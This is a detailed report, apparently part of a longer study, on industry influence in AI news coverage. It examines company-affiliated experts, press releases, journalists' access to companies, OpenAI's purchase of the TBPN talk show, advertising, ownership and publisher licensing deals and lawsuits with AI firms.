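Twelve of the roughly 300 people accounted for 64.1% of all mentions, and nine of the twelve had strong ties to industry. More than half of the academics in each country had never appeared in the news in connection with AI, although they were among the most cited in their field. After controlling for other characteristics, the Reuters Institute team found no significant relation between how often other researchers cited someone and how often newspapers mentioned them.

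The team used a regression to estimate the effect of company employment on mentions while holding constant citations, gender, length of career and whether the person was a computer scientist. Academics with company jobs received 34.6 times as many mentions as others in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States.

The multiples are imprecise. The published standard errors imply that the British figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 108, and the American one from about 9 to 48. Simple averages are lower. In Britain the 20 academics with company jobs had about eight times as many mentions each as the other 129, and in the United States the 29 with company jobs had about eleven times as many as the other 121. The model's adjustments may explain some of the difference between these averages and its estimates, since people with longer careers had more mentions. But there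 were so few affiliated academics, and a handful of them got so much of the coverage, that one or two famous names could change the estimates substantially. Eight to eleven times is a safer summary, and it is still a very large gap.

Some of that gap comes from people who are hardly academics. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had a university email address on Google Scholar, and seems to have been in the sample for that reason. When a newspaper writes about Hassabis, it is usually because of the company, so treating him as a professor with a second job raises the measured news coverage of such professors. The team also ignored ties to small start-ups and counted only clear paid employment, which would have had the opposite effect by classing some academics with a financial stake in AI as independent.

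The cause is also uncertain. Companies have publicity departments that can introduce their researchers to reporters, so a job at Google may bring an academic into the news. But companies also hire people who are already famous. One British technology journalist told the team that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", and the team raises the possibility that news mentions lead to company jobs instead of the reverse. The data cannot show which came first, because the team recorded employment only as of 2019 but counted mentions since 1980. A professor who became well known in 2012 and joined a company in 2018 would count as a company academic even in articles published before 2018.

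A third possibility is that both fame and job offers went to people who had worked on the techniques that suddenly became useful, regardless of their total citations. Comparing the same people's mentions before and after they took a company job would help separate these explanations, and newspaper archives and public CVs contain most of the data needed.

Whether DeepMind made a professor famous or hired a famous professor, the person in the article has an employer with products to sell. The difference matters more for judging journalists than it does for readers. If companies hire the experts newspapers already quote, a reporter who keeps calling the same trusted expert can end up with a source who has a commercial interest, without changing how they choose sources.

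The count covers mentions, so it also includes academics whom articles discussed without quoting, and it is limited to the most cited people in two countries. The 64.8% therefore shouldn't be applied to the scientists in the four-country sample or to the German ones, many of whom were not AI researchers. The 2019 study does show that a figure for "scientists" can contain a large and unmeasured number of company employees, so the 30% to 39% in the later studies is best read as an upper limit on the share of independent scientific voices.

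### Company ties since 2019

The pool of academics without company ties has probably shrunk since then. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of working practices in AI research, cites evidence that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry and that more researchers are moving there from universities. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. An equal split between companies and scientists is therefore an odd benchmark for fairness. Reporters have to ask the company that trained the newest system how it was trained, but they don't have to ask that company whether hospitals should use it.

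Estimates of how common company ties are among academics also depend on what researchers count. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They found at least one company author on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.7% of the papers came entirely from company authors, so about a quarter had both company researchers and authors from elsewhere. But a paper counts even if only one of its ten authors works for a company, so these figures are better evidence of how research gets done than of how many professors have a stake in the industry.

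Counting papers by who funded them gives a lower figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the largest technology companies funded 10% of papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022.

Both figures come from what papers state openly. The best attempt to find undisclosed ties is about social media research, but it involves several of the same companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) took 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for links between their authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. It looked for funding, employment and joint publications with company staff within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

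They found such a link for 49% of the articles. Only 13% declared a competing interest, and 20% showed a link anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a link. The definition is broad, since a single paper written with a Microsoft employee is enough, and many researchers would not consider that a conflict. But the search also missed many links. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors and found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them.

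Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that only 21% of authors had a link to a company, but almost every author with six or more papers in these journals did. Articles with company links also received about twice as much attention as the rest, both in the news and among other researchers and policymakers. So a reporter who looks for the most prominent person in the field, or follows up a widely discussed paper, will more likely than not find someone with a link to a company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't say whether the extra attention comes from company publicity, better data or the researchers themselves, a problem the 2019 study of AI academics also had.

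It is unknown whether AI research has as many undeclared links, but there are some signs that researchers do not routinely declare them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships, and suggests that researchers leave out such ties mainly because they think them irrelevant to their work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 2024 article calling for science-based AI policy did not disclose company affiliations held by five of its seventeen authors, including Meta's vice-president of AI research and co-founders of several AI start-ups.

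A reporter who wanted to check a researcher's interests would often have nothing to look up. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the leading conferences on language AI, did not at the time require researchers to declare their interests, although academic journals require it of the same researchers.

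## How press releases, access and novelty shape stories

Counting the people who speak in AI stories, however accurately, would not explain why reporters chose them. People who worry about company influence usually offer explanations that don't depend on reporters being biased. Companies send out ready-made material and decide who sees a new system early and who interviews the chief executive. They also launch products on fixed dates, which suits newspapers that need something new every day, and some now run their own shows and publications. Researchers have studied press releases most closely, by comparing published stories with the releases behind them, though rarely in AI news. The evidence that access and novelty shape coverage is mostly inference and reporters' accounts of their work.

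### Press releases as a subsidy

The communication scholar Oscar Gandy introduced the term "information subsidy" in 1982. He argued that companies, governments and campaign groups can get more of their message into the news by reducing the time and money reporters need to cover it. Suppose a reporter needs two days to find and check an original story, but two hours to write one from a press release. The company pays to produce the release, which supplies the facts, a quotation and perhaps a photograph. Even if these stories are all accurate, a newspaper that runs many of them will give more space to organisations that can afford publicity staff.

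Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, measured how much British news depended on this kind of material. They examined 2,207 home news stories from the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *The Times*, the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Daily Mail*, and 402 television and radio news items, all from two weeks in 2006. For each one they looked for press releases, official statements and news agency reports that the reporter might have used. They chose prestigious outlets because they expected the least dependence there.

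Researchers found that 19% of newspaper stories and 17% of broadcast items came wholly or mainly from public relations (PR) material. PR material played some part in 41% of newspaper stories and 52% of broadcast items. These are minimum figures, since they counted only the material they could find. In another 13% of newspaper stories, they suspected PR but could not trace it.

People often quote the study's much larger figure, that 60% of newspaper stories came wholly or mainly from "pre-packaged" sources. That figure is a poor guide to company influence because it includes copy from news agencies, which do their own reporting. The agencies do pass on publicity, though. Of the 259 stories that seemed to consist entirely of PR material, 47% closely matched agency copy, so a newspaper reporter could reprint a press release without knowing it.

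Business supplied 38% of the PR material in the newspapers, and charities and other non-governmental organisations supplied 11%. If business also supplied 38% of the stories that came wholly or mainly from PR, company publicity accounted for about 7% of the newspapers' home news. That is far below 60%, but the study left out the business sections, where much AI coverage appears.

Companies had a much smaller advantage over campaigners in quotations than in the material reporters worked from. Reporters cited business people in 17% of stories and pressure groups in 13%. If AI news follows the same pattern, even an accurate count of the people quoted will understate what companies contribute.

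A press release has more influence over what a story is about than over how the story treats it. The *Daily Mail* took a dry government release about guidelines for school nurses and turned it into a hostile front page about a "birth-control nurse". The online finance company Easymoney commissioned research to publicise its mortgages. The research claimed that young people were becoming more impatient, and newspapers reproduced the press release fairly uncritically. BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme also covered the subject, but it put the owner of the "Easy" brand on air with a psychologist, who criticised both the findings and the practice of commissioning hasty research for publicity.

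Few of the newspaper stories had that sort of second opinion. About 87% of stories relied on one main source, and the newspapers visibly tried to check its information or put it in context in only half of those. They did so thoroughly in fewer than one case in five. *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, the longer report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues behind the article, suggests why. Staff numbers on national newspapers had stayed fairly steady for two decades, while journalists were producing three times as much copy.

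All of this describes British news in 2006, not coverage of AI. The nearest evidence in AI coverage is one sentence that Tuasikal found repeated in articles on two competing Indonesian sites. The British method should be easier to apply to AI news than it was in the original work, because AI companies post most of their announcements online, where researchers can compare them with the articles that follow.

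### Exaggeration that began in universities

Health news offers a stricter test of whether the wording of a release affects the story. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles they described and 668 news stories about the same research. It counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

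The team looked for three kinds of exaggeration: giving readers more direct advice, applying results from animals or cells to people, and overstating cause. An example of overstating cause is writing that wine "increases" the risk of cancer when the researchers had found only that people who drink more wine get cancer more often.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases containing it | Share of news stories containing it when the release did | Share of news stories containing it when the release did not |
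|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims of cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Reporters added some exaggeration of their own. But at these rates, roughly 70% to 85% of exaggerated stories, depending on the type of exaggeration, followed a press release that was already exaggerated.

The press releases gained little from exaggeration. Among those with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the rest. The gap was also about seven points for exaggerated claims about cause and about animal research. None of these differences was statistically significant, but all three favored the exaggerated releases, so the data can't rule out a modest real advantage. Press officers who exaggerate to win coverage probably gain less of it than they expect.

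The 2014 study is correlational. Some findings are easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a reporter could overstate the same result independently, or a scientist could overstate it to both. A later paper, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, compared releases before and after the 2014 study received wide publicity. The share of releases that overstated claims of cause fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015. Exaggeration in the news also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the link between releases and news stories stayed strong. These results are consistent with reporters following the release, but they don't prove it.

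In most of these cases the universities had no product to sell, yet reporters still repeated their exaggerations. This is good evidence that the subsidy works whoever provides it and is not peculiar to industry. A university can exaggerate an AI result just as a company can. Companies may still benefit more, because they have more to spend on publicity. Their claims are also harder to check against published research, because a company can announce a new model without a peer-reviewed article. Researchers then have no baseline for measuring exaggeration, and reporters have little beyond the company's account.

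A trial would show whether press releases influence news coverage or merely coincide with it, and health researchers have already run one. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) used 312 press releases from nine press offices. The researchers left some unchanged and edited the others to match the claims to the evidence, add a warning about inferring cause, or both. A similar trial for AI would require companies to let outsiders tone down their announcements, and few are likely to agree.

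### Canada's familiar experts

The fullest study of how reporters produce AI news comes from Canada. *Entraîner l'actualité* ("Training the News", 2023), by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, combines a computer analysis of 7,244 articles with interviews of 14 journalists conducted in 2021. The articles appeared between 2012 and 2021 in *La Presse*, *Le Devoir*, the *Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's*. Seven of the journalists worked in English and seven in French, and most covered business or technology.

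The team used software to find the people named most often in the articles. Politicians and technology executives such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk came up frequently, but so did a handful of computer scientists.

| Person | Role during the period | Times named | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal; co-founder of Element AI | 491 | 344 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto; Google | 190 | 117 |
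| Stephen Hawking | Physicist who warned about AI | 71 | 63 |
| Jean-François Gagné | Co-founder of Element AI | 65 | 32 |
| Joëlle Pineau | McGill University; Facebook | 48 | 30 |
| Yann LeCun | Meta | 24 | 15 |
| Yves Gingras | Historian of science, critical of AI hype | 8 | 7 |

Bengio appeared in 344 articles, less than 5% of the Canadian sample, while Musk appeared in 12% of the British articles from 2018. The Canadian percentage is somewhat too low because the search also returned articles about an insurance group called iA and reviews of video games, which the team kept. Dandurand and colleagues also repeat an earlier finding that Bengio appeared in 93% of *La Presse*'s articles on AI. That can't be true of their own sample, because even if all 344 articles had appeared in *La Presse*, they would make up only 15% of the 2,295 from that newspaper.

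The software counted names, not quotations. An article built around an interview usually names the person several times. Bengio was named only 1.4 times per article on average, so many of his mentions are probably passing references. Hawking was the most prominent critical voice in the sample, though he had slightly fewer mentions than the Terminator, which had 79. He averaged 1.1 mentions per article, and most of the articles seem to have referred to his warning only briefly.

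Gingras, another critic, still appeared in only seven articles in ten years, although he studies the history of science and technology professionally and had told reporters that they had been naive about AI. The computer scientists and entrepreneurs in the table all had a company job, an advisory role or a founder's stake at some point in the decade. The British journalists whom the Reuters Institute interviewed in 2019 had noticed a similar overlap between sources and industry.

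The interviews help explain the repetition. One freelancer described having an article due the next day and calling existing contacts who would answer the phone and say roughly what the article needed. The reporter might call an ethicist for a piece about ethics, but not for one about a new mapping app. A 1,000-word column took two days and paid $200. Another interviewee said that Bengio explains things so well that even a reporter who is strong in mathematics finds it hard to stay critical. Canadian newspapers had also cut their full-time journalists from about 13,500 to 10,500 since 2008, leaving less time to look for new sources.

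An expert who returns calls quickly, speaks clearly and needs no checking provides an information subsidy without a press release, because they save the reporter money, whoever employs them. Reporters' preference for such experts favors helpful sources more than industry ones, and a critical sociologist who is good on the phone could benefit too. But large laboratories are more likely to employ someone to make sure reporters' calls are returned.

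Dandurand and colleagues go further and argue that these experts promote AI because their careers depend on its success. They did not code what the experts said, so this is an interpretation. Bengio's record complicates it, because he campaigned against autonomous weapons during the study period and in 2023 signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) treat the letter as another form of publicity, because it drew attention to distant dangers and made "responsible AI" look like the answer. They may be right about some signatories, but if both praise and warnings count as promotion, nothing a computer scientist tells a reporter could be evidence against the theory.

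Several of the journalists said that editors rarely told them what angle to take, but that people who choose to write about technology tend to like it. One estimated that 90% of coverage presents new technology with a "wow". Another, with more than twenty years' experience, said that reporters on the same beat are much alike and agree on what counts as news. On this account, executives get friendly coverage because reporters share their enthusiasm, and would get it even without sending out press releases.

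The business angle also had a domestic cause. Most Canadian technology firms sell to other firms, so newsrooms covered them as business stories. About a third of the French-language articles ran in business sections by the study's detailed count, though its summary gives nearly 45%. Public money mattered too. The federal government had committed more than a billion dollars to AI, and journalists hardly ever questioned the spending. In the Canadian evidence, the technology giants were one part of a close network of ministries, universities and start-ups.

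Only 14 people from a list of about 60 took part in the interviews, and they were looking back over as much as a decade. Their accounts are good evidence of how reporters understand their own habits, but they can't show how much coverage would have changed if the reporters had called other sources.

### Early access and the fear of losing it

Reporters need some things that only the company they are covering can give them. Before a launch, it may brief a few reporters under embargo, letting them see the material early if they agree not to publish before a set time. It may also let them try the system or interview the chief executive. An embargo can improve a story by giving reporters time to read the technical documents instead of racing competitors, but the company chooses who takes part.

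Critics worry most that reporters will leave out difficult questions because they suspect a harsh story would send the next early briefing to a rival. This is plausible because the company doesn't have to threaten anyone, but it is very hard to study because an article doesn't show which questions the reporter chose not to ask.

Access may be replacing the press release as a way to place stories. Mark Borkowski, a television presenter's publicist, told Lewis and colleagues that mass mailings no longer really worked. He preferred to "seed" interviews in a few chosen outlets and feed selected remarks to journalists he knew. Publicists have an incentive to make their work sound subtle. But if he was right, researchers who search for press releases will miss a growing part of publicists' influence on the news.

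One case in the Canadian interviews looks like an example of access shaping coverage. Element AI, the Montreal start-up that Bengio and Gagné founded in 2016, received admiring coverage for years, including talk that the next Google would be Canadian. One journalist told Dandurand and colleagues that several reporters knew the company had no working product. Coverage turned critical only after the American firm ServiceNow bought Element AI for very little in November 2020.

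Reporters may have stayed silent because they feared losing access, because their sources on the missing product would not speak on the record, or because they expected a product to appear eventually. The interviewees did not establish which explanation was right. Even if they had, the case would not be strong evidence, since a Montreal start-up had far less power over national newspapers than Google or OpenAI has now.

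Reporters also have good reasons to be critical. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Freethink that there is "no accountability in congratulating a company" for its AI, and that holding people to account is one of the main functions of news. Alarming stories also draw more readers, so a reporter who loses an interview but publishes a widely read exposé may still benefit, particularly at a large newspaper that companies can't ignore for long.

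Some of the reporting in 2026 fits this better than it fits the fear of losing access. No company would have used a briefing to pitch *Quanta*'s story about the GPT-4 system card or *The Philadelphia Inquirer*'s report on the industry's political spending. Even Axios, which depends heavily on conversations with insiders, used them to report fear inside the laboratories. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found a mostly cautious tone in three prominent American dailies, the kind of newspapers executives most want to talk to.

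These examples show that access doesn't silence the press as a whole. They are weaker evidence about an ordinary launch day, when a reporter must file a story after a few hours with a new system. Researchers could compare launch-day articles by reporters with and without early access to see which group quoted outside critics more often. The comparison would need care, because companies may give early access to reporters who already like them.

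### Why a launch makes an easier story than a slow change

News favours what has just happened, and a product launch is new by definition. It also has a date, a name, a picture and someone available to explain it, all of which slow effects lack. In one year, Northbeam, the invented firm whose program writes hospital discharge letters, might announce a trial, a launch, a first hospital contract and a round of funding, while doctors gradually stop reading the letters before they sign them. The change in doctors' habits has no date, so it becomes news only when somebody publishes a study or a patient comes to harm.

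A reporter who covered every one of these events fairly might write four stories a year prompted by Northbeam, or twelve over three years, and only one about unread letters in that time. This imbalance could arise even if nobody in the newsroom wanted to help Northbeam, no company exaggerated or withheld an interview, and the reporter quoted a critic every time.

One journalist at a Canadian newspaper recalled that start-ups had spent two years telling reporters that AI was working miracles in industry, until an editor assigned three journalists to find real examples in Quebec. They found very little and concluded that the companies had fooled them. One manufacturer claimed that a deep-learning system was ready to take over its production line, but the journalist visited and found that it wasn't. The journalist wrote the article and set it aside, hoping the company would switch the system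 on, but it still wasn't running in 2021.

News that an AI system doesn't work is arguably more useful to readers than news that one does, particularly when governments are subsidising the technology, but a continuing failure is not a new event. After the interview, the newspaper did publish the article, with the failures in the last section. Dandurand and colleagues take this as a sign that journalists did not consider failure newsworthy, and the journalist's own account supports them. The journalists who had done the search also began to demand concrete examples from companies before writing about them.

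Novelty can also hurt a company, and it probably explains Element AI's coverage better than access does. Reporters had known for years that the company lacked a product, but the sale gave them a news event in which to report it. Anyone who can create such events can attract coverage in the same way. A government can do it with a new strategy or law, as the rises in German coverage showed. Courts issue rulings on particular days, and universities time their press releases to a paper's publication. Companies have an advantage because they can produce events more often than a parliament or a court can, and choose when.

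AI's novelty also wears off. One Canadian journalist said that by 2021 a start-up's use of AI was no longer news because reporters took it for granted. ChatGPT made AI novel again a year later, and each clearly more capable system may do the same. If progress continues at its recent speed, companies will keep having new things to announce.

The finding that company products and announcements prompted nearly 60% of British AI articles is consistent with these influences, but it doesn't isolate the effect of novelty. Reporters might cover launches because they are new, because a press release makes them easy to cover, or because readers want to know what to buy. To separate these reasons, researchers would need to find launches without publicity, or publicity that didn't involve a launch, and check which made the news.

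### Companies that publish for themselves

Technology companies can also buy a media outlet instead of going through reporters. On 2 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a live talk show that the entrepreneurs Jordi Hays and John Coogan started in October 2024. The show runs for three hours every weekday, and Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) describes its following as small but influential.

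OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of TBPN on its own website. In the announcement, the executive Fidji Simo told staff that the company wanted to help create a space for "a real, constructive conversation" about AI. Simo promised that TBPN would continue to choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions. In the same message, Simo said that the show would be part of OpenAI's strategy department and report to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, and that the TBPN team would help with communications and marketing outside the show.

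After OpenAI acquired the tech talk show TBPN, Sam Altman wrote that he did not expect its hosts "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). He may well mean it, but the arrangement would still worry most newspaper editors, because the same people are supposed to judge the company on air and help it sell its products off air. TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media* reports that the show will wind down its advertising business. That removes pressure from sponsors but leaves TBPN more dependent on its owner.

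In the announcement, Hays said that the hosts had criticised the industry at times, but that "after getting to know Sam and the OpenAI team" they were most struck by the company's openness to feedback. Critics of access journalism predict this kind of change in reporters who spend a lot of time with executives. But OpenAI published the statement to mark the sale, so it is weak evidence of what the hosts thought beforehand.

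In coverage of the deal, a post on OpenAI's own site served as a press release. Coogan broke the news to TBPN's viewers by reading from the company's blog, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) took the detail that TBPN would report to Lehane from Simo's published message. Reporters also went beyond the post. Axios told readers that the deal was part of an effort to shape public conversation about AI, and Michigan Public noted that some people had taken it for a belated April Fools' joke.

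A company that can reach its audience directly needs reporters less, which weakens their position when they ask for an interview. Coverage could also become more critical if newspapers that no longer get first word of a launch try to find out what the company left unsaid. It is too early to know which will happen. TBPN probably has little effect on the general public, because its viewers mostly work in or around technology already.

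Researchers can test the show's independence more easily because TBPN's archive covers about a year and a half before the sale. They can count how often OpenAI's critics and competitors appeared as guests before and after April 2026, and compare how the hosts treated the company's failures with how they treated its rivals' failures.

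## Whether advertising, ownership and licensing deals change coverage

OpenAI's purchase of TBPN gave it control of a show that covers OpenAI. Few news outlets are owned by an AI company, but many take money from one for advertisements, the use of their articles or new staff. Critics suspect that the money softens coverage. If it does, that is economic bias in a strict sense, because the outlet would have printed something else without the payment.

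Researchers can't see how an outlet would have covered a story without a financial interest in it, so they compare outlets that have such an interest with outlets that don't. The best studies of this kind are about investment funds, cars and television licences rather than AI.

### Advertisers and bad news

American personal finance magazines recommend mutual funds and sell advertising to the companies that run those funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, examined mentions of funds in three such magazines and two newspapers between 1997 and 2002. In an average year, about 3% of the funds run by heavy advertisers in *Money* appeared on its list of 100 recommended funds, compared with 1.3% of the funds run by companies that did not advertise there.

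That gap could arise without bias, because companies with good funds may have more to advertise. Reuter and Zitzewitz compared funds of the same type in the same month. They adjusted for past returns, fees, size, independent ratings, mentions in the other publications and the company's total advertising, so that any remaining link would be with money spent in that publication. They then predicted each magazine's recommendations with and without the link to see how many changed.

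| Publication | Fund companies' share of advertising revenue | Average fund's chance of a favourable mention | Rise in that chance per $1 million of advertising | Recommendations that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Money* | 15% | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 8.5% |
| *SmartMoney* | 16% | 0.2% | 0.2 points | 22.1% |
| *Kiplinger's* | 28% | 0.08% | 0.1 points | 23.0% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 3.8% | – | None found | – |
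| *New York Times* | 1.1% | – | None found | – |

On the *Money* list, eight or nine of the 100 places went to advertisers' funds that would otherwise have just missed out. The link appeared only at publications that earned a large share of their advertising revenue from fund companies, as one would expect if advertising caused it. The newspapers showed no such link, but this is slightly weaker evidence of their independence than it seems, because their columns were a different kind of writing. The *Journal*'s column mixed good and bad news about funds and seldom told readers what to buy.

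Companies that started advertising in *Money* in the six months before the list came out were more likely to appear on it than companies that did not. Readers' long-standing tastes can't easily explain this difference. The study was not an experiment, and Reuter and Zitzewitz admit that they can't rule out other explanations, but they conclude that advertisers' influence is the most likely one.

Advertisers got more praise but no significant protection from criticism. Their funds later performed about as well as the funds they displaced, so readers lost little. An editor choosing among hundreds of similar funds could favour an advertiser without printing anything false. A reporter choosing which of several similar chatbots to review has the same freedom, but one deciding whether to cover a lawsuit against a chatbot's maker has much less, since readers can find the story elsewhere.

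*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) compared American newspapers' coverage of car safety recalls from 2000 to 2014 with the manufacturers' advertising in those newspapers. Recalls are a good test of advertisers' influence because manufacturers don't want them reported, but readers want to know if their brakes might fail. Praise is harder to interpret, since a motoring magazine may praise its advertisers' cars simply because its readers like them.

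Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Competition between newspapers for readers reduced the effect, and competition from online advertising platforms increased it. If these findings hold more widely, newspapers that have lost most of their advertising to Google and Facebook have become easier for the remaining advertisers to influence.

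### Owners with something to gain

The best-known evidence on ownership concerns the U.S. Telecommunications Act of 1996, which loosened the limits on how many television stations a company could own. *Corporate ownership and news bias* (Gilens and Hertzman, 2000) compared coverage of the change in newspapers whose owners stood to gain from it with coverage in papers whose owners did not, and found substantial differences that followed the owners' interests. Both groups were covering the same proposal at the same time, so a difference in events can't explain the result. But the papers may have differed in other ways, since ownership wasn't random.

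Snider and Page, in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, examined another part of the same law, which gave existing broadcasters free use of airwaves worth between $11 billion and $70 billion. They also concluded that owners' interests had affected news coverage. New America's summary of Snider's research, of the same title, reports the influence in newspaper editorials, where an owner's opinion is most expected. Snider and Page warn against generalising, because owners rarely have so much money at stake in one story. Their caution seems right for everyday news, but the stakes in AI may be comparable to those in the airwaves case.

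Local television provides stronger evidence still, because coverage can be compared before and after a station is sold. Chicago Booth's *How Media Consolidation Affects the News You See* describes research by Gregory Martin and co-authors on the three companies that now control about 40% of American local television news stations. News programmes changed after a takeover, and the changes varied with the buyer. This suggests that who owns a station matters, not only the cost-cutting that usually follows a sale.

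Several news outlets now have owners with an interest in AI. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos bought the *Washington Post* in 2013, and Amazon later invested heavily in the AI developer Anthropic. The Chinese company Alibaba, which builds its own AI models, bought the *South China Morning Post* in 2016. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, bought *Time* with his wife in 2018.

None of the counts of AI coverage described so far groups newspapers by their owners' interests, so the effect of these purchases on AI news is an open question. The 1996 studies suggest looking at events that would harm or benefit the owner's company, such as a competition case against Amazon, because newspapers with no technology owner were often enthusiastic about technology too. Opgenhaffen's sample of *Post* and *New York Times* articles runs from 1985 to 2020, which includes years before and after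 Bezos's purchase, so comparing the change at the *Post* with the change at the *Times* would be an easy first test.

### Licences and lawsuits

AI companies train models on large collections of text that include news articles, and their chatbots look up recent articles to answer questions. Publishers can license these uses or sue over them. Rob Kelly, who tracks the licensing deals, had logged 99 by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The deals were becoming less likely to cover training and more likely to cover articles that chatbots summarise for users, who often don't click through to the publisher.

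OpenAI and News Corp announced one of the widest agreements on 22 May 2024. Under the deal, described in OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), OpenAI gets current and archived articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times* of London, the *Sun*, *The Australian* and others, which it may show in its answers and use to improve its products. News Corp also agreed to share "journalistic expertise". The companies did not announce a price.

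Publishers were still signing new deals in late 2026. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported on 30 November that the magazine publisher had signed a multi-year licence with Meta. Earlier that month, Anthropic paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. Until then, Anthropic had relied on the argument that it didn't need permission to train on published text.

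Other buyers pay publishers according to how their articles are used. Perplexity, an AI search company, set up a $42.5 million pool for publishers whose articles its users read or its software draws on, the Columbia Journalism Review reported, and Microsoft was preparing a marketplace with the Associated Press and two other publishers as partners. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer for a collective licence that works like music streaming, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026). Payments under the licence depend on how much of an article the AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher.

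The type of contract probably affects how much pressure a company could put on a publisher. An advertiser can leave at short notice, but a company with a multi-year licence has less to threaten a publisher with until renewal. Under a collective licence, a single AI company would find it hard to punish a single newspaper. However, a publisher that earns more when people use chatbots has a financial interest in their popularity, whatever it thinks of any particular maker.

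OpenAI also gives money to newsrooms without buying their articles. Axios reported in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) that OpenAI had committed $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, over two years to the American Journalism Project, a charity that funds non-profit local news. This followed $5 million, plus $5 million in credits, in 2023. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that in September 2026 OpenAI added $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits to a programme at the Lenfest Institute, another journalism charity, that pays for AI specialists at local newsrooms.

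OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, Tom Rubin, told Axios that these partnerships serve the company's mission because they show that the technology can benefit society. That is good publicity for OpenAI, though it doesn't make the grants a bribe. The funding can also end. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that Facebook and Google each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years, and that Facebook's owner, Meta, later wound down most of its funding. A small newsroom that relies on OpenAI's tools for fundraising or translation has more to lose than News Corp does, although it also writes far fewer stories about OpenAI.

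Other publishers have sued. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, saying that the company had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a rule in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the *Times* and other publishers in the case claim 10.8 million works. As of 2 November 2026, the judge had not yet decided whether either side could win without a full trial.

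In a September 2026 filing, the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI, arguing that the public benefits of training on such text "far outweigh any competitive harm". The *Times* replied that the administration was helping "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" at the expense of people whose work they had taken (Richer 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

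Publishers that sue AI companies also have a financial interest. American law normally sets minimum damages of $750 per infringed work, which would come to about $8 billion for 10.8 million works. The court has already narrowed some of the claims, and the publishers would get nothing if they lost. Still, a critic who suspects News Corp of going easy on OpenAI should also suspect the *Times* of going hard on it. But the *Times* published its reporter's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's chatbot ten months before it sued, which is evidence against a simple version of that suspicion.

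A publisher can sue AI companies and still be willing to sell to them. The *Times* has said that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly", and in October 2026 it joined a coalition that wants common standards for licences, according to Tobitt (2026), *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. Eight newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital have also sued OpenAI. The *Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* sued Perplexity in December 2025, three months after Penske Media sued Google over its AI summaries, according to Briefly's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*.

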